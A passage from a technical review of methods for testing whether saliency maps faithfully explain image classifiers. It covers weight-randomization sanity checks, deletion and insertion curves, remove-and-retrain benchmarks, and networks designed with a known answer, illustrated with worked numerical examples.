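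The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained.

This experiment covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so it provides no direct evidence about ImageNet networks. Digits on a black background also make it easy for a map to keep the shape of its input. Some of the change would occur even without shuffling the labels, because two networks trained on correct labels from different starting weights also differ.

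### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for three photographs and found a striking resemblance, which was closest for guided backpropagation and its variants. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may think it shows why the network answered "bird", although an edge detector can produce the same outline without the network.

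To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network with one small filter, a ReLU at each position and an output that sums the responses. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some of the ReLUs are inactive, so the gradient changes.

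For example, suppose a filter covers two neighbouring pixels in a row and computes 2 × (right pixel) − (left pixel). If the pixels in the row have brightness 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, the filter's response is positive everywhere except where the brightness drops. There it is 2 × 1 − 9 = −7, which the ReLU replaces with zero. The table gives the gradients for the four middle pixels.

| | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
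|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The gradient stands out only at the edge, although the filter has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks but do not prove it.

Guided backpropagation produces maps that keep their outlines when the network's weights are random. This is stronger evidence against the method than the maps' resemblance to the output of an edge detector, because a faithful map of a network that relied on outlines would also be full of outlines.

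### Do the results depend on signs and black pixels?

Before the full study appeared, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that this finding came from two choices in the analysis. Both had helped develop Integrated Gradients, and they defended only that method, using MNIST.

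Sundararajan and Taly objected to the absolute values and to the inclusion of black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero for any network, so two maps of the same digit automatically agree on most of their pixels. They showed that two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of each list is replaced with zeros in the same positions.

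When they compared the absolute values of only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit image by two different sets of random numbers produced results with an average correlation of 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the image. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero.

The objection about signs holds for rank correlation, and the later study reported results with and without signs. The objection about black pixels matters much less for ImageNet, where few photographs are mostly the exact colour of the baseline. Neither objection removes the visual problem, because on Inception v3, SSIM and HOG similarity also stayed high for Integrated Gradients, and Adebayo and colleagues computed both from signed maps. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures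 rather than numbers, and that a careless display can lose information that the scores contain.

Rescaling each saliency map for display hides the overall size of its scores. Sundararajan and Taly found that the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero as they randomized the network, a drop that the rescaled maps don't show.

A method that fails the sanity checks can also pass after a small change. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the logits, not just the one for the chosen class, and sets some scores to zero based on the comparison. Both gradient times input and relevance propagation pass with this change. The paper also calls for less disruptive checks, since randomizing a layer or shuffling all the labels changes a network drastically.

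### Does the task cause the similarity?

A different objection, from Yona and Greenfeld (2021) in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, is that a trained network and a random one can have similar maps even if the method describes both correctly. If a digit is the only thing in the image, a correct map for the trained network should highlight it, and the random network's filters also respond to it because there is nothing else to respond to. Many ImageNet photographs have one centred object, so they could cause the same problem.

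Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a factor that influences both the network and the images used for the test. They propose averaging over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x)

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image. A method can therefore pass with a difference on only one task.

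In one set of experiments, the tasks were designed so that a trained network should ignore part of the image. In the ImageNet version, each input combined two small photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another five that included baboon. The label always came from the first group. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 labelled about 77% of test pairs correctly. In the published examples, its maps from both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlight only the espresso. The maps for a ResNet-18 with random weights, or for the pre-trained one before fine-tuning, highlight both photographs.

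This result shows that guided backpropagation depends on the network, contrary to the strongest reading of the earlier experiment, but it doesn't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs. In this task, a baboon is never the answer, so the network can learn to filter it out in its convolutional layers. Even a saliency map that was only a partial copy of the image would then omit the baboon. When a network has classes for both objects in a photograph, it needs the features of both, and guided backpropagation still separates the classes poorly.

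Yona and Greenfeld accept that a saliency method should depend on the network, but conclude that the randomization test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They suggest comparing methods on specific tasks where researchers know the correct map.

### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that saliency methods ranked differently on randomization tests than on tests that alter the image. On ImageNet networks including ResNet-50, guided backpropagation did poorly under randomization. But it did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of each photograph and measured how far the class score fell. They traced the discrepancy to the measures used to compare maps for similarity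 and to the order of randomization.

SSIM rewards noise. For windows A and B at the same place in two maps, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean score in a window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance between the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose a method ignores the network and returns the same map twice. With a variance of 1 in each window, the covariance is also 1 and SSIM is 1. Now add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map. The variances rise to 4 while the covariance stays at 1, so SSIM falls to about 2/8 = 0.25. The method still ignores the network, but its test result has improved.

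Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so low similarity between the gradient maps of different networks may partly reflect that noise. A method that drew new random dots for each network would get an almost perfect result on this test.

The order of randomization matters because the lower layers keep their learned weights until late in the test. If these layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, later layers can't use it, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, randomized the rest with five different sets of weights and computed maps by relevance propagation. The maps still highlighted fish outlines and facial features, and still gave lake and grass low scores.

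Strong responses also tend to survive randomization. Suppose a unit with random weights receives ten inputs of 5 and ten inputs of 1. When the larger inputs together raise the unit's total, the smaller ones have only about a 6% chance of raising it by at least as much. Areas that produced strong responses in the lower layers therefore usually still dominate the output. Skip connections in ResNet-34 preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of that network, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

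These arguments are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, particularly when only some layers are random. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, which failed the original test because its maps hardly changed even when every layer of Inception v3 was random and no learned features were left. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the network's behaviour and therefore the map. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization affects a method's maps, not to choose between two methods that pass.

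### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of each photograph before comparing them, and randomizes the network from the bottom up. Averaging removes much of the noise that lowers SSIM and so makes a method look better on the test. On ImageNet, similarity rose sharply for the gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only part of it.

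Their efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and measures how evenly they are spread, using entropy:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result of the test is the relative rise in ξ after randomizing the whole network. If a map has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in four bins, its entropy is about 0.94. If the random network's map has a quarter of the pixels in each bin, the entropy is 1.39, a rise of about 47%. Hedström and colleagues expect a rise because a random network's output is less certain.

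This measure avoids the problems of SSIM but ignores where in the image the scores are. If randomization moved the highlight from a beagle's ears to the lawn but left the distribution of scores the same, the result would be 0, as it would for an unchanged map.

The efficient version produced a very different ranking, with guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was consistently best. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of relevance propagation ranked below random scores, though by small margins.

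Hedström and colleagues also measured each test's reliability. A reliable test should give stable results after slight changes to the images or weights and different results after disruptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69 on the two ImageNet networks, the smooth version 0.53 to 0.69 and the efficient version 0.55 to 0.71, depending on which saliency methods they compared. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the original scored higher than a revision for some groups of methods.

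The maps from every method they tried changed to some extent under randomization, so they concluded that all the methods pass the yes-or-no test. Adebayo and colleagues had judged that guided backpropagation fails because its maps changed so little. Whether a method passes therefore depends on how much change is required, and there is no agreed threshold.

### How researchers use the test in 2026

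Researchers still run the test on new methods, usually on a fully random network. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two networks that have no negative weights and whose outputs differ by exactly the original network's output. Their method, SplitLRP, applies relevance propagation to this pair. On a sample of ImageNet-S images, its maps hardly changed under randomization as measured by HOG similarity (about 0.99) and rank correlation (about 1.00). SSIM was only 0.47 and 0.56 in two settings, so a researcher who reported SSIM alone would have found a clear change.

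SplitLRP was also the most robust of the listed methods on VGG-16, as measured by how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly. A map that depends little on the network can easily do well on this measure, since a constant map would be perfectly robust.

SEAMS, the search for a small sufficient set of pixels, gave the opposite result. Trędowicz and colleagues, whose experiments cover both ConvNeXt and transformers, compared its masks before and after full randomization on 100 ImageNet validation images. The correlation was 0.278, and the area selected by both masks was 4.2% of the area selected by either. The masks should depend on the weights, because the search uses the network's output at every step. But two searches on the same network can also produce different masks, so the fairest comparison is with the similarity between repeated runs without randomization.

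Fully randomizing a network can make the test less informative. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the test on 565 ImageNet-S images and includes a ResNet-50 whose output, after randomization, no longer depends on which superpixels are visible. LIME and KernelSHAP then return a constant map. Correlation is undefined for a constant map, so the paper sets the similarity to 0, the result expected of a method that depends on the learned weights. A constant map is correct for such a network, but returning one shows little about whether the method can find the evidence that a working classifier uses.

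Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. The claim that they are necessary needs a qualification, because a faithful map should change only as much as randomization changes how the network uses the image. Passing can't establish faithfulness, because random dots pass, and so does Grad-CAM, which can highlight parts of an image that a network cannot use.

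## Experiments that remove the highlighted pixels

One way to test a saliency map is to hide the pixels with the highest saliency scores and measure how far the class score falls. If a network relies on a beagle's ears, hiding them should lower the probability of "beagle" more than hiding a patch of lawn. This test is more direct than randomizing the network's weights, because a map that changes completely under randomization can still highlight the wrong part of a photograph.

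### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two measures and used them to evaluate their own method, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image. They wanted to avoid judging maps by the boxes people draw around objects, because a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it.

To produce the deletion curve, the software removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and reruns the network after each step. The curve plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. The insertion curve starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

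Suppose a photograph has four equal regions and the network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9. Removing the regions in the order of one map lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. In the order of another map, it falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so it adds 0.25 times the average of the probabilities before and after it:

First map: 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.275

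Second map: 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.15) = 0.55

The first map is better by this measure because its area is lower.

Deletion tests whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the network's prediction, while insertion tests whether they are sufficient. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a network might give "beagle" a probability of 0.9 if either the ears or the muzzle is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. A map that highlights only the ears would then do well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the muzzle would still be visible after the ears were removed.

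| Order of the regions | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ears, muzzle, grass, sky | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ears, grass, sky, muzzle | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The second order ranks the muzzle last, below two regions that have no effect. The insertion curve can't show this mistake, because the ears alone already bring the probability to 0.9.

Removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in small blurred areas from their surroundings. For insertion, they prefer to start from a blurred image, because restoring an oval area on a plain background might make the network classify the image as a balloon.

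On ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. It also did better than occlusion and LIME, and the ranking on VGG-16 again put it first. The deletion test favors RISE because both hide pixels by setting them to zero.

### Unfamiliar images as a rival explanation

Like masking methods, deletion curves can't separate the loss of evidence from the network's reaction to an unfamiliar image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large that reaction can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

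The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images. The original network failed mainly because it had never learned to classify images with so many pixels removed. A steep deletion curve is weak evidence that a map has found the important pixels if removing random pixels can produce a similar drop.

The problem can also distort comparisons between methods. Removing the pixels that a gradient map ranks highest leaves fine speckle across the photograph, whereas removing those that Grad-CAM ranks highest leaves one or two large holes. The network may react differently to speckle and to holes, regardless of which pixels it used to recognise the beagle.

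### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate the two effects:

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

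The new networks were trained on images with pixels removed, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that those pixels held information the networks can't get from the rest of the image. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and level of removal. They compared the results with those from a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the classifier.

The gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than the random ranking on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food. The same three methods had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance across the noisy copies, both did far better than the random ranking.

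Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling out. If a pixel's gradients in four noisy copies of an image are 3, −3, 2 and −2, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 6.5. Squaring the maps of the three basic methods, without averaging, also made them perform slightly better than the random ranking. Squaring can't change a ranking based on absolute values, so the original rankings probably kept the signs and placed strong negative evidence last. The way the researchers ranked the pixels may therefore explain part of the poor result.

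The two successful variants may also have done better partly because they removed compact regions. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) examines this kind of bias on datasets other than ImageNet. In its experiments, smoothing a map with max pooling or a Gaussian blur usually improved the map's ROAR result, although smoothing can't add information about the network.

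Retraining also changes what the experiment measures. The original network produced the maps, but other networks take the test. Suppose an image has three inputs, where s is the signal and n is a disturbance:

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n, x₃ = n

A network that computes x₁ − x₂ needs x₂ to recover the signal. If x₂ is removed, a retrained network can compute x₁ − x₃ instead and recover the signal equally well. A faithful map that ranked x₂ highly would therefore fail ROAR, because ROAR measures whether the information is still available in the image, not whether the original network used x₂.

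Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this ambiguity. They fitted a linear model to 16 inputs that shared a random disturbance, only four of which carried information about the label. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the other twelve, unless they retrained the model. They treat this drop as misleading because the twelve inputs carried no information about the label. But a least-squares model can use those inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it, so the original model probably did depend on them.

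A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map highlights exactly the pixels that show a beagle, removing them leaves a beagle-shaped hole, and the outline may be enough to identify the class. Accuracy could then stay high even though the map was right.

The amount of training required limits how often anyone can run the test. Testing eighteen methods at five levels, with five networks each, takes 450 training runs on ImageNet. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels, with three runs each, and uses CIFAR-10's small images because 120 runs on ImageNet were too many.

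Using fewer classes makes retraining practical. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) applies a variant called DiffROAR to four sets of images, including a ten-class ImageNet subset. It compares networks trained on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels with networks trained on images that keep only the lowest-ranked ones. Both groups train on equally damaged images, so the difference in their accuracy depends less on the damage. If the map ranks informative pixels first, the networks trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

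Gradient maps could fail the DiffROAR test badly for ordinary networks, but they did reasonably well for adversarially robust networks, which are trained on images altered to fool them. The result therefore depends on how the classifier was trained as well as on the saliency method. DiffROAR shares ROAR's main limitation, since it measures what new networks can learn from the selected pixels. With only ten classes, those networks might be able to classify the images from the background alone.

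### Less conspicuous filling and networks that expect gaps

Filling the gaps with more natural-looking pixels makes retraining unnecessary. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes ROAD ("remove and debias"), which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. The original network is then tested on the filled images. The filling also makes the outline of the removed area harder to see, so the area's shape gives the network less of a cue.

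To check whether ROAD could replace retraining, the paper ranks eight saliency methods with and without retraining. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring ones were. These experiments didn't use ImageNet. The high correlations show that ROAD, which takes less computation, can substitute for retraining with the same filling, but they don't show that either ranking is right.

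Estimating pixels from their neighbours also removes less information. If a missing pixel lies between two with brightness 100 and 104, the estimate is about 102, which is probably close to the original. Replacing scattered pixels that a map highlights may therefore hardly affect the network, even if it depends on them. ROAD tests whether the network needs detail that can't be estimated from the surrounding pixels.

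*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead fine-tunes the classifier on images with a patch missing, so that the test images resemble its training data. It divides each image into 16 patches and, during fine-tuning, removes one patch half of the time. The test uses the intact image and 16 copies that each lack a different patch, and checks whether the map's scores for the patches correspond to the changes in the output.

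Because the classifier was fine-tuned on images with such gaps, a change in its output is easier to attribute to the missing patch. But the fine-tuned network is a modified version of the one people want to explain. The test also removes only one patch at a time, so like occlusion it misses evidence that another patch can replace. Each patch is 56 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image, so the test doesn't measure whether a map ranks the details inside a patch correctly.

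Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested a transformer on breast scans and found that the choice of filling can hide real differences between saliency methods. When they replaced patches with an extreme black value, a random ranking had a deletion area of 0.355, and the saliency methods ranged from 0.346 to 0.358. When they instead excluded the patches from the transformer's calculations, the random ranking rose to 0.512 and the methods ranged from 0.336 to 0.417. A standard convolutional network can't exclude patches this way, because its filters need a value at every position.

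### How reliable the measures are

There is no standard test of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic measures for explanations of all kinds, found 362 relevant publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups. A measure can only be trusted if it gives consistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used statistics from psychological testing to check how well a measure's rankings of saliency methods agreed from image to image.

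Their measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues tested one convolutional network on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, with four saliency methods and an edge detector. The highest alpha for any measure was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which ranked low on most images.

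With 10,000 images, each method's average score was still very precise. But because agreement was low, the method with the best average may not give the best map for a particular photograph, which matters to someone trying to understand a single mistake.

The order of removal mattered even more. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour, gradient times input ranked first if they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, and last if they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first. In the second case, the edge detector was among the best methods, even though it doesn't use the classifier. It gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with another uniform colour removes little that identifies the object.

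If the filling is the same, removing the lowest-scoring pixels first produces the same images as an insertion curve, in the opposite order. The reversal in ranking therefore suggests that insertion and deletion can favour different methods even without the change from a constant filling to a blurred one.

Filling the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour also changed the ranking. Across images, the correlation between scores from the two fillings ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 for the four saliency methods. One reason is that painting an edge in the average colour may only change its contrast, while random colours break it up. Tomsett and colleagues present these results as proof that the measures can be unreliable, not as an estimate of how unreliable they are for other networks.

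Other measures compare the size of the scores with how much the output changes when pixels are altered. Tomsett and colleagues changed one pixel at a time and correlated each pixel's score with the change in the output. The average correlation was close to zero for every method. Murphy and Shrestha ran a similar test on ImageNet with random groups of pixels, comparing the sum of each group's scores with the change in the logit. Their own method did best, with only 0.080 on ResNet-50. The next best reached 0.036, and the plain gradient was indistinguishable from zero. Removing random groups also creates images unlike the training data, so some of these low results may be due to the test rather than the methods.

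### Why sparse and coarse maps get different results

Vandersmissen and Oramas compared the measures on their 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet-1k classes. The table gives the average areas for ResNet-50.

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.062 | 0.237 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.076 | 0.440 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.168 |
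| Occlusion | 0.107 | 0.255 |
| RISE | 0.132 | 0.499 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.165 | 0.492 |

RISE and Grad-CAM are the two best methods on insertion and the two worst on deletion. Across all six methods, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.66. Whether Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients ranks higher depends on which of these two standard measures is used.

Vandersmissen and Oramas suspected that sparsity was responsible. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad give high scores to a few scattered pixels, while RISE and Grad-CAM highlight broad areas. Restoring scattered pixels reveals no recognisable part of the object, but removing them can disrupt the network's filters across the whole image. To test this, they blurred the sparse maps. The insertion area rose from 0.237 to 0.377 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.168 to 0.400 for SmoothGrad. The deletion area of Integrated Gradients got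 worse, rising from 0.062 to 0.131, while SmoothGrad's barely changed.

Blurring SmoothGrad's maps more than doubled their insertion area, although blurring adds no information about the classifier. A low insertion area may therefore mean only that a map's scores are too scattered. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports the same trade-off on 1,000 ImageNet images with another convolutional network, where sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion. The paper favors deletion because the first altered images are close to the original photograph, while insertion starts far from it.

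A third measure, average drop, is even more sensitive to sparsity. It is the percentage by which the class score falls when the photograph is multiplied by the map, so a lower value is better. Multiplying by a sparse map leaves an almost uniform picture in which few classifiers could recognise anything. The average drop was 15% for Grad-CAM and 97% for Integrated Gradients, though blurring reduced the latter to 59%.

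Vandersmissen and Oramas also correlated the insertion and deletion scores of individual images and found values between −0.62 and −0.84. They conclude that the two measures define a good explanation in opposite ways. These correlations are weaker evidence than the averages. The text leaves some doubt about whether they reversed the deletion scores first, and if they didn't, a negative correlation would mean that the measures agree. Even if they did, differences between images could produce the result. Before any reversal, both scores tend to be higher for a photograph the network is confident about than for one it is unsure about, whatever the quality of the maps.

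The choice of filling made less difference in this study than in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. Scores from different versions of the deletion test correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.96, and scores from different versions of the insertion test correlated at 0.76 to 0.94. On these ImageNet images, the choice between insertion and deletion affected the result more than which version of either test was used.

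### Methods that optimize the curves

If a good map is one that does well on these curves, a method can be trained to produce one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* with Ra-NEM, a second network that ranks an image's pixels using the classifier's internal responses. During training, the software picks a random number k, keeps only the k highest-ranked pixels and fills in the rest. It then adjusts Ra-NEM, but not the classifier, to raise the probability that the classifier gives to its original prediction. Repeating this for many values of k approximates the whole insertion curve.

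Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, so higher scores are better. Ra-NEM came first on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a transformer, but fifth on VGG-16, 0.139 behind RISE. They suggest that it sometimes selects the wrong part of the image because it predicts a ranking in one pass, without trying out masks on that image.

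The scores again depended on what replaced the removed pixels. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros, 0.429 with noise and 0.261 with blur. It outperformed RISE and Integrated Gradients with all three fillings, but it had also been trained with all three, so a filling not used in training would be a stricter test.

Møller and colleagues argue that optimizing the insertion curve is equivalent to optimizing the deletion curve if both use the same filling. This is true of their formula for deletion, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, but not of the original deletion curve, which removes the highest-ranked first. In the earlier example, the two rankings of the beagle's regions had equal insertion areas but deletion areas of 0.4 and 0.8.

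A single ranking may also be unable to give the best set of regions at every size. Suppose the ears are the most useful single region, but the muzzle and one eye together are more useful than any pair that includes the ears. A map that ranks the ears first can't have the best pair in its first two places. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that real networks probably violate the assumption that the best small set is always part of the best larger one, although their method can still be applied.

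Ra-NEM also did well on a measure it wasn't trained on, the share of the image that must be replaced before ResNet-50 changes its answer. On average, this was 17% when pixels were replaced in the order of Ra-NEM's ranking, 24% with RISE's ranking and 31% with Integrated Gradients'. Ra-NEM's advantage therefore isn't limited to the area under the curves. But the test again replaced pixels with zeros, so the network may still have been reacting partly to the zeros themselves.

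A high score on these curves means that changing pixels in the order the map ranks them, using a particular filling, changed the network's output quickly on average. This is useful evidence if the map also scores better than a random ranking and an equally compact map that ignores the classifier. It doesn't establish that the map is right for any one photograph, and deletion scores are only weakly related to how well maps help people predict a network's answers. For a method trained on the curves, a high score mostly confirms that the training worked, so checking the method's faithfulness requires a different kind of test.

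## Tests on networks and images with a known answer

Researchers can test a saliency map without removing pixels by arranging in advance which part of an image can affect the output. They either cut a network's connections to part of the image or design the training images so that only one feature predicts the label. A high score outside the part that can affect the output is then an error, even if the map looks convincing.

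### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built such a network from VGG-16. They removed the last max pooling step, which left final feature maps of 14×14 cells. They also kept every weight between the lower nine rows of cells and the first fully connected layer at zero throughout training, so only the upper five rows reach the classifier. A cell in the fifth row is centred about 72 pixels from the top of the image and responds to a patch 196 pixels high, so the network can use the top 170 rows of pixels. The other 54 rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect its output.

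After training on ImageNet-1k, the network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the cut. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually show the object in the centre.

They then made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one validation photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The join is easy to see, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind. They cropped these pictures so that one animal lay mostly in the unseen strip.

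The measure is a ratio of norms, where the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores:

μ = ‖scores in the bottom 54 rows‖ / ‖scores in the whole map‖

A correct map has a ratio of 0, and a map with the same score everywhere has a ratio of √(54/224), or about 0.49. The table gives the average ratios, multiplied by 100, for methods that add up weighted feature maps.

| Method | What determines the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
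|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | The gradient in each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | The class score when the image is masked by the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | The fall in the class score without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | The average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | The average gradient, counting strong responses more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | A weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
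| Opti-CAM | A search for the map that best preserves the class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | The strongest pattern across the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The measure squares the scores, so a ratio of 0.227 means about 5% of the squared total lies in the unseen strip. EigenCAM does slightly worse than a uniform map. The ratios vary a lot between images (the standard deviation for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX is 13.4), so a gap of one or two points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

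The scores in the strip arise because every method except HiResCAM applies one weight to a whole feature map, including the cells that the classifier ignores. Enlarging the maps doesn't explain these scores, since interpolation only mixes neighbouring cells and the cells that reach the classifier are several rows higher.

HiResCAM makes a different mistake by always giving a score of zero to part of the image that can affect the output. The gradient is zero in the lower nine rows of cells, so the map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but everything above the bottom 24% can affect the output. The ratio doesn't count the error in the remaining 37%, because it only penalises scores in the bottom 24%.

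### The theorem on untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can highlight unseen areas before any training. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², except that those for the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero. If V is greater than 20, the average Grad-CAM score of a cell over all such random networks is at least

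[(V − 20) / √V] × √(h′w′ / 16π) × [τ² / (hw)] × ‖m‖

where the feature maps measure h by w cells before pooling and h′ by w′ after it, and m is the patch of image under the cell. This lower bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black. It is also the same for identical patches in the seen and unseen halves.

The average is positive largely because Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU. With random weights, a cell's total is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU keeps only the positive totals. The theorem therefore describes an average over random networks and doesn't guarantee a highlight in any particular one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the theorem's main limitation is that it covers only untrained networks, and they trained the masked VGG to find out whether the problem persists after training.

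They add that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. However, Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information at the final layer of an ordinary ResNet, so this error doesn't arise there.

### Photographs joined in a grid

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, joined four ImageNet validation photographs in a 2×2 grid. They used VGG-11 and ResNet-18, smaller relatives of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and chose only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. They computed a map for the class of one photograph and scored it by

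L = (positive scores in that photograph) / (positive scores in the whole grid)

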